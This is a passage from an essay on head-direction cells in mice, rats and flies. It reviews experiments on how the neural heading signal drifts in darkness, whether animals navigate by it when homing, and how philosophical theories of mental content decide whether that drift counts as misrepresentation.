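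Ajabi and colleagues explain the after-effect as an uneven recalibration in which the brain comes to weight turns in one direction more than turns in the other. In the equation, g then has two values, one for each direction. A plain bias would produce a similar drift in a mouse that moved its head constantly. The two explanations should differ when the mouse holds still, because unequal gains cause drift only during turns, while a bias moves the bump even without them. The rotation did not last, and the bump began to settle as it neared its original orientation.

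### Smell as a landmark

Many recordings in the dark look surprisingly stable, given how readily the bump drifts. Van der Goes and colleagues compared tuning curves from successive two-minute blocks and found a median shift of 25.6 degrees with the light off and 15.9 degrees with it on. The difference is less than 10 degrees, even though their dark periods lasted at least five minutes. Grieves and colleagues recorded blindfolded rats for four minutes in the dark and found that preferred directions stayed clustered around those measured in the light. They concluded that vision is not necessary for stability.

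Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, propose instead that such animals still have landmarks they can smell. They recorded thalamic head-direction cells in mice that go blind by about one month of age. The cells were sharply tuned, and their preferred directions remained stable over ten minutes and when the mouse returned to the same arena. Rotating a visual cue had no effect on the preferred directions, but they followed the floor when it was rotated without being cleaned. Each mouse had started on a floor that no other mouse had explored, so it must have relied on smells in the material or on ones it had left there itself.

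Asumbisa and colleagues then destroyed the smell-sensing neurons in the nose. Over a ten-minute recording, the cells in the blind mice no longer preferred any direction. In sighted mice that had lost their sense of smell, the cells were tuned normally with the lights on and not at all with the lights off. Shaving the whiskers barely affected tuning in blind mice. A loudspeaker under the arena played white noise to mask other sounds.

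The cells' joint activity still formed a ring when the team analyzed it without reference to head direction. The team also computed a new tuning curve each time the mouse completed a full turn, which took 25 seconds on average. Over these short periods the cells were as sharply tuned as usual, but their preferred directions shifted from one period to the next, and cells recorded together shifted together.

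Because of drift, an experimenter who saw only a ten-minute average might conclude that the cells had stopped following direction, when they had only lost a fixed reference. Averaging over a session smears each cell's true tuning curve across all the offsets that occurred. If the offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s radians, averaging multiplies the usual measure of sharpness, which runs from 0 to 1, by e^(−s²/2). A standard deviation of 60 degrees leaves 58% of the original sharpness, and one of 120 degrees leaves 11%.

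Some of the drift in these mice came from a low turning gain. The decoded heading covered less total angle than the head did, and it fell short most during fast turns. The shortfall was significantly larger in the mice without sight or smell than in control animals. Smoothing the decoded trace should produce a shortfall in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall in these mice.

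Asumbisa and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of stable tuning in the dark reflect leftover sights or smells. The rats of Grieves and colleagues are a difficult case for this view, because the team changed the paper on the floor before the dark recording in one experiment. But the walls could still have carried a smell, and four minutes is a short test. If drift is a random walk, its typical size after four minutes is only 63% of its size after ten. The clustering test can also be positive when individual cells have drifted by tens of degrees, as long as they still centre on the old direction. The internal heading may also drift less in rats than in mice.

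Landmarks also explain how preferred directions in Taube and colleagues' rats could stay stable for days. A ring that only added up turns could not keep them stable for that long.

### Whether other regions keep the true heading

Drift in the thalamus would matter less if another part of the brain kept an accurate heading. Van der Goes and colleagues tested one candidate, the retrosplenial cortex, which receives visual information. When a landmark moved, the shifts in the two regions typically showed no measurable lag at a resolution of 20 milliseconds, although the researchers had expected the retrosplenial cortex to shift first.

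The thalamic and cortical headings also drifted together in the dark. The correlation between their offsets was 0.26, much the same as with the light on, and low enough that the cortical heading may also move somewhat independently. When the head turned quickly in the dark, the correlation dropped to 0.18. The team also looked for pairs of cells in which a spike in one was reliably followed within a few milliseconds by a spike in the other. Among 5,056 pairs, they found 348 such connections from thalamus to cortex and only 4 in the opposite direction. The cortex seems largely to receive the thalamic heading along with its errors, although these recordings sampled few cells in the cortical layer that projects back to the thalamus.

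Wen and colleagues found a similar result in grid cells, which are further along the pathway. Grid cells come in groups with different spacings, and the groups they recorded at the same time drifted together in the dark.

### Losing the heading and getting it back

In darkness, faster and longer rotation disrupts the cells' directional tuning as well as displacing the bump. Grieves and colleagues spun unrestrained, blindfolded rats on a platform by hand at about 260 degrees a second for a minute. The cells kept firing at their usual average rate, but their firing largely stopped varying with direction. Their tuning recovered during the next two minutes of free movement, still in the dark, but their preferred directions were now at a random angle to the old ones. With the lights on, the cells kept roughly their old preferred directions even during the spin.

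It's unclear whether the bump broke up during the dark spin or only moved too fast for the tuning curves to capture. The team computed those curves over windows of at least ten seconds. At 260 degrees a second, a turning gain of 0.86 would make the bump fall a full circle behind the head in ten seconds, flattening the tuning curve. But they found no steady lag in the first revolutions, so the slippage would have to be irregular. Pairs of cells recorded together could show which happened, because a bump that slips keeps the angle between their preferred directions constant. There were only six pairs, and during dark spins their agreement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0575).

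When tuning recovers, the rat begins again in the equation with a new ε(0) that is unrelated to its actual heading. Decoding alone would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal a shifted reference frame. Visual landmarks affected which direction the cells came back to, but they did not speed up the return of tuning, which took about as long in the light as in the dark.

When a landmark reappears, it usually removes the offset that built up in the dark, which Ajabi and colleagues call a reset. In some sessions the bump took more than 30 seconds to match the stripe, and in a few it did not align correctly. Resets were faster when network gain dropped further just after the stripe came on, and when the mouse had been turning its head slowly just before.

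Network gain was also lower when the bump had further to travel, whatever the speed of the reset. Ajabi and colleagues take this to mean that gain reflects an estimate of the mismatch between the internal heading and the landmark. If so, it might provide the error detection that the simplest ring model lacks. But a ring in which distant cells inhibit one another could show the same relationship without any such estimate, because landmark input far from the bump would suppress the bump more than nearby input would. Distinguishing these explanations would require finding a circuit that responds to the drop in gain as a sign of error.

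### Noise, miscalibration and memory

The evidence for noise is strongest in the head-fixed mice, whose grid orientation drifted with the square root of distance, and in the first dark period, before the experimenters had moved any landmark. Miscalibration accounts for the lag in restrained rats and for at least part of the drift in mice without sight or smell. The rotation that outlasted the moving stripe is also miscalibration, but the experimenters had induced it. The return towards an earlier orientation depends on memory and probably also on smells or other features that the animal can still sense. To work out how much each cause contributed to a particular offset, researchers would need many long recordings in darkness from animals without smells to guide them, and would have to compare the offset with every turn.

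Because of memory, drift can also make the mouse's internal heading more accurate relative to the chamber. After the first shift of the stripe, the bump was aligned with the stripe but 90 degrees out of line with the platform and the rest of the chamber, which had not moved. As the bump drifted back in the dark, it moved away from the stripe's last position and closer to alignment with the chamber.

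## Whether animals act on the drifted heading

Heading drift in the dark is a better candidate for error if it sends the animal the wrong way than if nothing in the animal uses the drifted signal. Van der Meer (2007) put the alternatives in the title of a doctoral thesis, *Neural compass or epiphenomenon?*, where an epiphenomenon is a by-product with no effects of its own.

There are three kinds of evidence. In a *correlation*, the animal's mistakes vary with the drift of its cells. This could happen because the animal steers by the bump, or because a faulty sense of turning affects the bump and the animal's movements separately. In an *intervention*, the experimenter moves the bump and the animal's path changes too. That rules out a common cause, provided the experimenter has disturbed nothing else that guides the animal. In a *dissociation*, either the cells' heading or the animal's behaviour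 changes without the other. This is evidence against the animal using the cells' heading, at least in that task.

### What drift should do to the way home

Many of the relevant experiments use homing, in which an animal leaves a refuge, finds food in an open arena and returns. In the dark it has to find its way back by dead reckoning, which biologists call path integration.

Suppose it does this with the internal heading. If step i has length d_i and the bump then points in direction φ_i, the animal's internal estimate of the way back to the refuge is the vector

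H = −Σ_i d_i (cos φ_i, sin φ_i)

To go home, the animal turns until the bump points along H, and then runs. Suppose the offset stays at 40 degrees for the whole trip. The offset rotates H by 40 degrees one way, and steering by the same displaced bump rotates the run home by 40 degrees the other way. These rotations cancel, so the animal returns to where it started.

The animal heads in the wrong direction only if the offset changes during the trip. If the food is a straight-line distance of 50 cm from the refuge and the bump slips by 30 degrees while the animal picks up the food, the animal sets off 30 degrees wrong and ends its 50 cm run 26 cm from the refuge. If the bump instead slips by the same amount at a steady rate on the way out, H already includes half of the slip, and the run home is only 15 degrees wrong. The homing error can therefore differ from the drift even in an animal that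 relies completely on the ring.

The calculation also implies that, for homing, the bump only has to keep the same reference direction for the whole trip, even if its heading relative to the room is wrong.

### Drift that predicts the animal's path

Valerio and Taube (2012), in *Path integration*, recorded thalamic head-direction cells in blindfolded rats that left a refuge at the edge of a large circular arena, searched for food and returned to the refuge to eat it. They compared the cells' preferred directions during the search with those in the refuge before the trial, so the measured shift excludes any offset already present before the rat left. According to a review by Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019), *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior*, this shift correlated strongly with the error of the rat's return. In The Dartmouth's *Study analyzes brains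 navigation capabilities* (2012), Taube said that the cells' firing indicated from the rat's first step whether it would make an error, and how large. If so, the mistaken run cannot have caused the shift, though something else could have caused both.

Rats usually make fewer than ten such trips a day, which leaves few data points for linking cells to behaviour. Najafian Jazi, Tymorek and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction*, automated the task for mice. A mouse crosses a bridge from its home base to a circular arena, searches for a lever, presses it and goes back for a food pellet. The lever moves between trials. The team analysed 4,453 trials, 2,024 of them in darkness, from 13 mice. They measured homing error as the angle, seen from the centre of the arena, between the bridge and the point where the returning mouse reached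 the edge. The median error was 4.26 degrees in the light and 18.15 in the dark. Random running would give a median of 90. The arena was 80 cm across, so an error of 18 degrees is nearly 13 cm along the edge.

The error grew with the length and duration of the search in the dark, but neither correlation was significant in the light. We would expect this if the mice add up their movements and correct the total when they can see landmarks. Smell might have helped them too, as it helped the blind mice of Asumbisa and colleagues. A fan blowing air at the centre of the arena, meant to disrupt smells from outside it, did not significantly change the mice's accuracy. But only six mice took part, so the statistical test could reach significance only if all six changed in the same direction.

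Najafian Jazi and colleagues then recorded 438 cells in the hippocampus, a structure important for spatial memory, in a second group of mice. About a quarter of the firing fields, the areas in which a cell fires, kept the same position relative to the lever as it moved from trial to trial. For example, a cell might fire whenever the mouse was north of the lever. In 24% of the cells with such fields, activity predicted which way the mouse would run home.

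Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, used the same task to follow drift in grid cells. Measuring a grid's orientation normally takes several minutes of running, but a search in the dark is often much shorter. They therefore trained an artificial neural network, on data from free foraging, to estimate the mouse's position within the repeating grid from the cells' activity at each moment. The change from one estimate to the next gives the direction of movement indicated by the grid cells. They measured the drift of the grid's orientation on each trial as the angle between this direction and the mouse's actual direction of movement, averaged over part of the trial.

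The decoder worked well enough in 24 sessions from seven mice. The drift grew with the duration of the search. It also correlated with the direction of the run home, whether the team measured the drift during the search, at the lever or on the way back. At the lever, the correlation was positive in all 24 sessions. The correlation during the search is especially useful because the mouse had not yet started home. Half of the sessions came from a single mouse, but the main results remained when the team excluded that mouse.

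The recordings also show a mismatch in position, separate from the drift in orientation. Once the mouse reached the lever in the dark, errors in the decoded position built up faster. Peng and colleagues found that the grid had shifted sideways, without rotating, to line up with the lever instead of the room. This is a change of reference frame, as when an experimenter rotates a cue card, and need not be an error. The orientation error that had built up during the search remained after the shift. The direction signal therefore seems to carry over from one reference frame to the next, along with any drift it has accumulated.

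These correlations don't show how much of the homing error comes from drift in orientation. In the head-fixed mice of Wen and colleagues, random drift of the grid would have a standard deviation of only 3 to 5 degrees after ten metres of running, much too little to produce a median homing error of 18 degrees over that distance. Freely moving mice also turn their heads, so a badly calibrated turning signal could add to the drift. But a mouse that knows its heading perfectly will still run in the wrong direction if it has misjudged its position.

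### From grid cells to the ring

Both mouse experiments recorded cells outside the ring, so implicating head-direction cells requires assuming that the ring's drift had turned the grid or the hippocampal fields. Peng and colleagues offer some support for this assumption. Head-direction cells and grid cells lie side by side in the same layer of the medial entorhinal cortex, and inactivating head-direction cells disrupts the firing of grid cells. But they also cite a molecular manipulation that impaired grid coding and path integration while leaving head-direction coding intact, so homing errors can arise downstream of the ring.

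Place cells, which are hippocampal cells that fire in particular places, may be a fair guide to the ring while a mouse is running but a poor one when it has stopped to look around. *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics* (2025) describes simultaneous recordings of place cells and head-direction cells. A lasting conflict between an animal's own movement and what it saw changed the gain with which the cells added up that movement. The change was the same in both populations while the animal ran forward, but the head-direction cells did not show it when the animal stood still and scanned with its head. The two populations also shifted differently relative to landmarks.

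A better test would record the thalamic ring and the grid on the same dark trials. If the ring's drift rotates the grid, the two should drift together from trial to trial, and the ring's drift should predict homing errors at least as well as the grid's does. Shifting only the ring's activity bump should also rotate the grid and the animal's path home.

### Moving the bump

The simplest way to displace an animal's internal heading is to turn the animal without it noticing. In a 2010 experiment described by Dudchenko and colleagues, van der Meer and colleagues held rats at the centre of a platform after the rats had found food there, and sometimes slowly turned the platform by 90 degrees. The rats then shifted where they looked for their nest correspondingly. In the rats whose head-direction cells were recorded, the shift in firing correlated with where the rats chose to look. However, the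 rotation could have shifted the cells' firing and the rats' choice separately.

Another way is to interfere with the ring's inputs. Cullen and Taube (2017), in *Our sense of direction*, explain that damage inside the ring should disrupt directional firing in the areas it projects to, whereas damage to the areas that feed the ring leaves its connections intact. The bump then survives but drifts, because the signals that normally move or reset it no longer control it. This is useful for studying error because the animal keeps a well-formed bump in the wrong place.

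Butler and colleagues (2017) tested this in rats, in an experiment that Dudchenko and colleagues also review. They used light to silence neurons in the nucleus prepositus, a brainstem area on the pathway that carries turning signals to the ring. In the dark, the preferred directions of the head-direction cells became unstable, although the rats moved about normally. The same treatment made rats miss their refuge in a homing task, and the size and direction of their errors were within the range expected from the cells' instability.

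Dudchenko and colleagues call this evidence indirect. They recorded the cells and tested homing separately, so they could not check whether the direction in which the bump slipped matched the direction of the rat's error on each trial. The nucleus prepositus may also send turning signals to circuits outside the ring, and disrupting those signals could have been enough to mislead the rats. The experiment shows that disturbing a pathway that steadies the bump makes rats lose their way, but it doesn't show that the bump's position is the cause.

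In fruit flies, researchers can image all the heading neurons at once while moving the bump. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* explains the method. PEN1 neurons signal to the heading neurons how fast the fly is turning. Researchers genetically modify the PEN1 neurons to make a receptor for the molecule ATP, so that ATP excites them, and then puff ATP onto them. The bump moves as if the fly had turned.

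Green and colleagues (2019) moved the bump in tethered flies that were walking steadily in one direction. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position, which took them off their course in the outside world. This behaviour would make sense if the fly compares the bump with a stored goal and turns to reduce the difference. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes neurons that make this comparison and strong anatomical pathways from their brain region to DNa02, a neuron whose activity predicts large steering movements. The route from the bump to the fly's legs is much better known than any such route in mammals.

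An abrupt artificial jump differs from natural drift, but a circuit that receives only the bump's position has no information about how the bump got there. If the goal stayed fixed on the ring while the bump drifted slowly, the same comparison would keep producing small turns, which would hold the bump close to the goal while the fly's real path curved.

### When cells and behaviour come apart

In *On the behavioral significance of head direction cells*, Golob and colleagues (2001) tested the assumption that rats use the direction signalled by head-direction cells in spatial tasks. Their rats learned to find water in one corner of a square box with a cue card on one wall. Dudchenko and colleagues report that the cells' preferred directions shifted during the task, but the shifts did not consistently accompany changes in the corner the rats chose. Golob and colleagues then tested the rats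 in a rectangular box where the rewarded corner was in the same position relative to the card. The cells' preferred directions changed in 92% of these tests, yet the rats chose the correct corner 78% of the time. In a second experiment, the rats' choices were again inconsistent with the cells' preferred directions on most trials.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rats find the corner by the bump alone. But a choice among corners is a coarser measure than a homing angle. Seen from the middle of a square box, the corners are 90 degrees apart, so a rat that steers 30 degrees wrong will still end up nearest the right one. Small shifts could therefore go unnoticed in the rats' choices, but large ones should show up.

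The card probably guided the rats more directly than the ring did. Suppose a rat's chosen direction is a weighted average, wφ + (1 − w)λ, of a direction φ based on the ring and a direction λ based on the card. (This formula works only if the two directions are not too far apart.) If w is 0.1, a 60-degree shift of the bump changes the chosen direction by only 6 degrees. In the dark, where the rat can't see the card, w could be close to 1. Golob and colleagues' result is evidence that w was small in a lit box, but it does not show how large w is when landmarks are missing.

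Agreement between cells and behaviour is also hard to interpret when landmarks are visible. In 1997, Dudchenko and Taube trained rats to find food on one arm of a maze surrounded by a black curtain with a white section. When they moved the white section by 90 or 180 degrees, the cells' preferred directions and the rats' choices usually moved with it. But the rats may have followed the white section without using the ring.

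In other experiments, the cells stayed stable while behaviour varied. Muir and Taube (2004) trained rats on a maze with one indirect route to water, then gave them a choice of several routes, including one that led straight there. The cells kept their alignment with the start of the maze, but the rats' choices varied from trial to trial. This is weaker evidence than Golob and colleagues' result that rats don't use the cells' heading, because a rat could use the heading correctly and still be wrong about where the water is. Weiss and colleagues (2017) also found stable cells and varying choices when disoriented rats searched the corners of a rectangular box, but the rats did better the more trials the cells had remained stable.

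Animals can also find their way with no usable signal from the ring. Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013) tested rats upside down, a position in which head-direction cells lose their directional firing. The rats reached an escape hole from two familiar starting points, apparently by habit, but failed from a new one. Animals with damage to the head-direction system often show only mild or temporary problems in mazes, which suggests that they too can use other methods. These experiments test whether an animal can manage without the ring, so they provide less evidence about whether a working ring would mislead it.

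Studies of brain damage help narrow down which consumers matter. Dudchenko and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsal tegmental nucleus, an early stage in the system, are worse at homing but still better than chance. At most about an eighth of the neurons there are head-direction cells, and roughly three quarters track the speed of head turns, so the impairment may come from the loss of other signals. Damage to the postsubiculum left homing intact in one experiment but impaired it in another. *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation* suggests that a direct connection from the thalamus to the retrosplenial cortex could be enough for homing. If so, the projection from the presubiculum to the entorhinal cortex may not be the one that matters most for homing.

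Dudchenko and colleagues also propose that the results are mixed because the brain contains more than one kind of head-direction cell. They distinguish traditional cells, which depend heavily on signals of turning, from cells driven mainly by the surroundings. In the retrosplenial cortex, Jacob and colleagues (2017) found cells that fired in opposite directions in two connected chambers with oppositely placed cue cards, while traditional cells in the same area kept the same direction in both. Kornienko and colleagues (2018) put mice in a box and switched between two patterns of light on its walls every two minutes. Some direction-tuned cells shifted with the patterns, while others recorded at the same time did not. If a rat's choices don't match the direction signaled by its thalamic cells, they may still match the direction signaled by direction-tuned cells elsewhere.

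A dissociation therefore shows only that behaviour did not follow the recorded cells in one task with certain cues available. Grid cells, for example, might still have used the bump at the time, and the animal might follow it in other circumstances. The clearest dissociations come from tasks where the animal could rely on a card, a distinctive box or a familiar route. Cells and behaviour agree best in homing tasks without useful visual landmarks, where drift also builds up. Animals therefore seem to depend on the ring most when its heading is most likely to be wrong.

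## Whether drift in darkness is misrepresentation

Before we can call the drifted heading wrong, we have to know what it represents, and theories of content disagree about how to settle that. We can test them all on a hypothetical mouse. It walks 50 cm from its refuge to a food dish in the light, with the bump correctly aligned. From the dish, the refuge lies at 126 degrees (north is 0 and east is 90). The lights go out while the mouse faces north. Over the next two minutes it moves around the dish and turns a net 450 degrees to the right, a full circle and a quarter, so it ends up facing east. Meanwhile, the bump has moved 486 degrees, which puts it at 126. Of the extra 36 degrees, 27 come from a turning signal that is 6% too strong, and 9 from noise.

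The bump now matches the stored direction of home, so the mouse runs. But its head points at 90 degrees instead of 126, so it runs 36 degrees off course and after 50 cm is 31 cm from the refuge. The example assumes that the mouse steers by the ring, which the homing experiments make likely but don't prove in mammals.

### Content as covariation

On the simplest theory, a state is about whatever it reliably varies with. Dretske gave a strict version in 1981. A signal carries the information that the head is at 126 degrees only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that the head is at 126 degrees is exactly 1. In darkness the probability is lower, because the bump sometimes slips. On this account, the bump then carries no information that the head is at 126 degrees, rather than false information, so there is no error.

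If we relax the standard from certainty to reliable causation, the bump has content again, but the content is too broad. A head at 126 degrees puts the bump at 126 in the light, and a head at 90 puts it there after a slip of 36. If the bump represents whatever puts it there, its content is "a head at 126, or a head at 90 after a slip of 36", which is true of the mouse even after the slip. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Anything that seems to cause an error can be counted among the things the state correctly represents.

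Dretske first proposed that a learning period fixes a state's content. During learning, the state occurs only with its proper cause, so later occurrences with other causes can be false. The ring has a similar period, when landmarks keep the bump aligned with the head while new connections form. Jerry Fodor objected that what would have happened during learning also matters. If the lights had failed then, drift would also have put the bump at 126 when the head faced another direction, so the link was disjunctive from the start. The ring's learning also has no clear end. When Ajabi and colleagues moved their stripe, two minutes of exposure loosened an alignment that had survived 20-second exposures.

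Fodor's alternative was asymmetric dependence, in which a wrong cause produces the state only because the right cause does, while the right cause would still produce it if the wrong one never did. This works for the 27 degrees due to the turning signal. If turns had no effect on the bump, exaggerated turns would have none either, whereas removing the exaggeration would leave the normal link intact. It does not work for the 9 degrees due to noise, because noise would still move the bump, sometimes to 126 degrees, if every connection between head and ring were cut. Fodor could call that an accident outside the laws that fix content, but noise along the ring accumulates at a predictable rate, which is unusual for an accident.

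Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that neither Dretske's proposal nor Fodor's does what its author hoped. The disagreement has lasted. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers who held that nobody ever properly solved the disjunction problem, while the blogger thought the theories had made important progress.

### What the ring is for

In 1986 Dretske turned to biological functions, and his main example, which Feser retells, was a marine bacterium with a magnetic sensor. In the northern hemisphere the sensor steers the bacterium along the earth's magnetic field, down and away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill it. A bar magnet held nearby can steer it up into that water instead. The sensor has then misrepresented where oxygen-free water is if its function is to indicate such water, but it has made no error if its function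 is to indicate the local magnetic field. The bacterium's need for oxygen-free water doesn't settle which function the sensor has, because an accurate field sensor normally meets that need.

The same problem arises for the ring, with turning signals in place of the magnetic field and heading in place of oxygen-free water. Dretske thought that creatures might escape it if they had several routes to the same state and could learn new ones. The ring fits that description unusually well. A card, a smell or a series of turns can each bring the bump to 126 degrees, and a mouse can learn a new landmark in minutes. No permanent list of stimuli covers all these routes, but they have the heading in common. Slater replies that the appeal to learning still does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. A critic could also list the routes that a particular mouse has learned so far.

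Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates her approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up, and to a snake alarm by looking down. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. For the bacterium, the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* accordingly give the content as a direction away from oxygen, not towards north.

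The mouse's consumer is whatever starts the run when the bump matches the stored direction of home. Running at that moment is appropriate only if the head points at 126 degrees, measured in the same frame as the outward trip. The head points at 90 degrees, so the bump is false. Having the bump match the sum of its turning signals would not help the mouse.

Millikan (2021) argues in *A Bet With Peacocke* that items unique to one individual can still have functions defined by evolutionary history. This answers the doubt that evolution gave this bump position a function, given that the mouse may never have been in this room before and its ancestors had not. Selection need only have favoured a general rule for mapping bump positions onto directions, and the new position then gets its function from that rule.

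This approach also suggests how precise the content is. If the refuge is 10 cm wide, a mouse that runs 50 cm can be about 6 degrees off and still hit it, so past successes required only a heading within roughly 6 degrees of the bump. By that standard, a slip of 36 degrees makes the bump false, but a slip of 4 degrees would not.

Karen Neander's theory, set out in a 2017 book, focuses on the system that produces a state. On her theory, the state represents whatever that system was selected to respond to by producing it. A toad, for example, snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are food. On a consumer theory, the toad's visual state represents food, whereas on Neander's it represents something small, dark and moving. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats this dispute as part of a more general indeterminacy problem, which has made some philosophers doubt the whole project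 of explaining content in naturalistic terms.

The two approaches differ less over the ring. Although the ring responds to turning signals, which seems to favour those signals as the content, Neander adds that when a system responds to something nearby as a means of responding to something further away, its state represents the further thing. If selection favoured rings that followed turning signals because this made them follow the heading, the bump represents the heading and is wrong when it drifts.

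Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what he calls task functions. These are outcomes that a system achieves robustly, from different starting points and in different conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised. Returning to the refuge from wherever the food is, for example, can be a task function. Shea later defended the idea against critics by arguing that stabilising processes select for robust outcomes, and that relying on useful relations to the world is a good way to achieve them.

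One such relation is structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states match relations between things in the world. In Shea's definition, an animal can exploit a correspondence if its later processing is systematically sensitive to the internal relation and the matching relation in the world matters to the animal. The correspondence fixes content when it also plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the animal performs its task, meaning that it does not explain the animal's success only by way of another correspondence.

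The ring seems to meet these conditions. Khona and Fiete note that equal distances along the ring manifold correspond to equal turns of the head. A homing animal uses these distances, because its way home depends on the angles between its successive steps. By contrast, Shea denies that honeybees exploit the orderly relations between dances for different directions, because a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with others.

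On this account, the bump in the example means that the head points 126 degrees to the right of the direction that counted as zero on the outward trip, when it actually points 90 degrees to the right. If the bump had been off by a constant 36 degrees from the start, this content would have been true, and the mouse would have got home.

### Resemblance, glosses and the denial of content

Cummins holds that structure alone fixes content, while use fixes only the target. The ring's symmetry is a problem for this view, because rotating the whole ring by 36 degrees leaves every structural relation unchanged. The ring as a whole resembles the circle of headings, but nothing in its structure makes a particular bump position represent 126 degrees rather than 90.

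A sequence of bump positions has more structure than a single position. In two minutes the bump moved 486 degrees while the head turned 450. If the target is how far the head has turned since the lights went out, the sequence misrepresents it by 36 degrees. The resemblance theory can therefore find an error over the whole period of darkness, though not in the state of the ring at one moment. But a mirror image of the sequence would preserve all the distances, so something other than resemblance must distinguish right turns from left.

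Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, who also base content on resemblance, require that closer resemblance cause greater success. Experimenters can test this claim, and the homing data fit it. The mice's runs home deviated further when the grid cells' orientation had drifted more in the dark.

Frances Egan would accept all the numbers in the example but deny that calling the bump a misrepresentation states a further fact. In her view, a computational theory attributes only mathematical content, which here means that the circuit adds up its input around a circle. Researchers then describe the result as a heading because this helps them explain what the circuit does for a mouse in a room, and the bump is wrong relative to that gloss. The bump also has a smaller error relative to the mathematical description, because a perfect integrator given this turning signal would have reached 117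 degrees, which is 9 degrees from the bump's position.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further. They accept that evolution has shaped animals to respond to particular things, but deny that such basic responses have contents that could be true or false. On their view, the mouse has gone astray and its ring has failed to keep it on course, but nothing in the mouse is false. Hutto's earlier *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* proposed a "modest biosemantic theory" of content without truth conditions.

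Hutto and Myin base part of their case on robots built by Rodney Brooks, which move around without a stored model of their surroundings. In *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, one reader asks why we should think these robots have cognitive capacities, and Gualtiero Piccinini replies that Hutto and Myin rely on intuition for that claim. The mouse is a harder case for them either way. A Brooks robot can react to what its sensors currently detect, but our mouse cannot see, or perhaps smell, anything in the direction of home, so its run depends on a state carried over from the outward trip. Hutto and Myin can describe the bump as simply a cause of the run. But to explain why the run missed by 36 degrees rather than some other angle, they still have to compare the bump with the head's actual direction, and most researchers would call that comparison a measure of error.

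### Whether the ring is right about something else

The main alternative is that the bump correctly represents something other than the heading. Its defenders usually propose either the turning added up since the last landmark, or the heading in a rotated frame. Each proposal covers more than one possible content. (The ring keeps no count of full circles, so 486 in the table means 126 plus one circle.)

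| Possible content | According to the bump | In fact | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading in the frame of the outward trip | 126° | 90° | 36° |
| How far the head has turned since lights-out | 486° | 450° | 36° |
| Sum of the turning signals since lights-out | 486° | 477° | 9° |
| Sum of everything that has moved the bump, noise included | 486° | 486° | Always zero |
| Heading in a frame rotated by the current offset | 126° | 126° | Always zero |

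"Integrated turning" could mean any of the middle three rows. If it means the turning of the head, the error in the mouse's bump is unchanged. If it means the sum of the turning signals, the error shrinks to 9 degrees. The error disappears only if the content includes the noise, but then it is zero by definition, so we learn nothing about this mouse by calling its bump correct.

The last row has the same defect. The zero of the rotated frame lies at 324 degrees only because the bump has slipped by 36, and if the bump slips further, the frame moves too. When an experimenter turns a card, by contrast, the card fixes the frame, and the bump can be wrong relative to it. A rotated frame is a serious candidate for the content when something other than the bump sets its zero.

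The remaining candidate for what the bump represents is the sum of the turning signals, the counterpart of the magnetic field in Dretske's example. This reading allows some error, so we can't dismiss it as trivial. But when the light comes back on, the landmark pulls the bump from 126 degrees to about 90. This shift corrects an error if the bump represents the heading, but it would replace a nearly correct total with a worse one if the bump represented the sum.

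The reset alone is limited evidence, because it can happen without anything detecting a mistake. But the connections that produce the reset are better explained as a way to keep the bump aligned with the animal's surroundings than as a way to corrupt a record of its turns.

Homing is stronger evidence. The sum of the turning signals helps a mouse get home only when it matches the direction of the head, so its role in explaining success is mediated, in Shea's sense, by the heading. In the example, the mouse also travels out in the light, when the landmark keeps the bump aligned, and runs home in the dark, using the same stored vector for both. If the bump represented heading in the light and summed turning signals in the dark, matching one against the other would make sense only because the two normally agree. The consumer receives only the bump's position, with no sign that its meaning has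 changed. This counts against a possible defence, that each reading is correct and the consumer's mistake is to treat them as equivalent.

Researchers can also separate the candidates by moving an animal's surroundings around its head. Sit and Goard (2023), in *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex*, fixed mice's heads inside a real, walled chamber that floated on a cushion of air and that the mice could turn with their paws. Of 2,665 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, 373 (14%) followed the mouse's orientation relative to the chamber, though its head never turned relative to the laboratory. When a motor rotated the chamber instead, the proportion was almost the same.

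Sit and Goard then compared the same cells while the chamber turned around the mouse and while the mouse turned inside a stationary chamber. Each cell tended to prefer the same direction relative to the wall pattern in both conditions. The preferred directions covered the whole circle, including directions in which the cue card was out of view, so the cells were not just responding to the sight of the card, although somewhat more cells than expected preferred the direction in which the card was straight ahead. When Sit and Goard replaced all the cues, the preferred directions of most heading cells in a recording shifted by the same angle.

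The direction of the head relative to its visible surroundings stayed the same in the two conditions. These cells can't have been representing how far the head had turned in the laboratory, which was zero while the chamber moved. They also weren't adding up signals from the inner ear, which detected no rotation. However, some cells changed their preferred directions between conditions, perhaps because the mice could see landmarks beyond the chamber walls.

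This result came from recordings in the cortex, not the thalamic ring, and from tests with visible cues, whereas our mouse is in the dark. Ajabi and colleagues partly address the first difference. They slowly rotated a stripe, and the thalamic bump followed it without any matching signal from the inner ear. As for the second, if the bump represents heading relative to the surroundings in the light, we would need a reason to think that this changes when the lights go out. The ring loses its landmarks then, but its consumers appear to keep using it in the same way.

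The heading relative to the surroundings is therefore the best candidate for the content. If that is the content, our mouse is wrong by 36 degrees.

### Error in a healthy ring

Nothing in the mouse is malfunctioning. Its 6% miscalibration is larger than the 2 to 3% lag that Grieves and colleagues measured in restrained rats, but even a perfectly calibrated ring would drift in the dark. If misrepresentation required a malfunction, this drift would not count.

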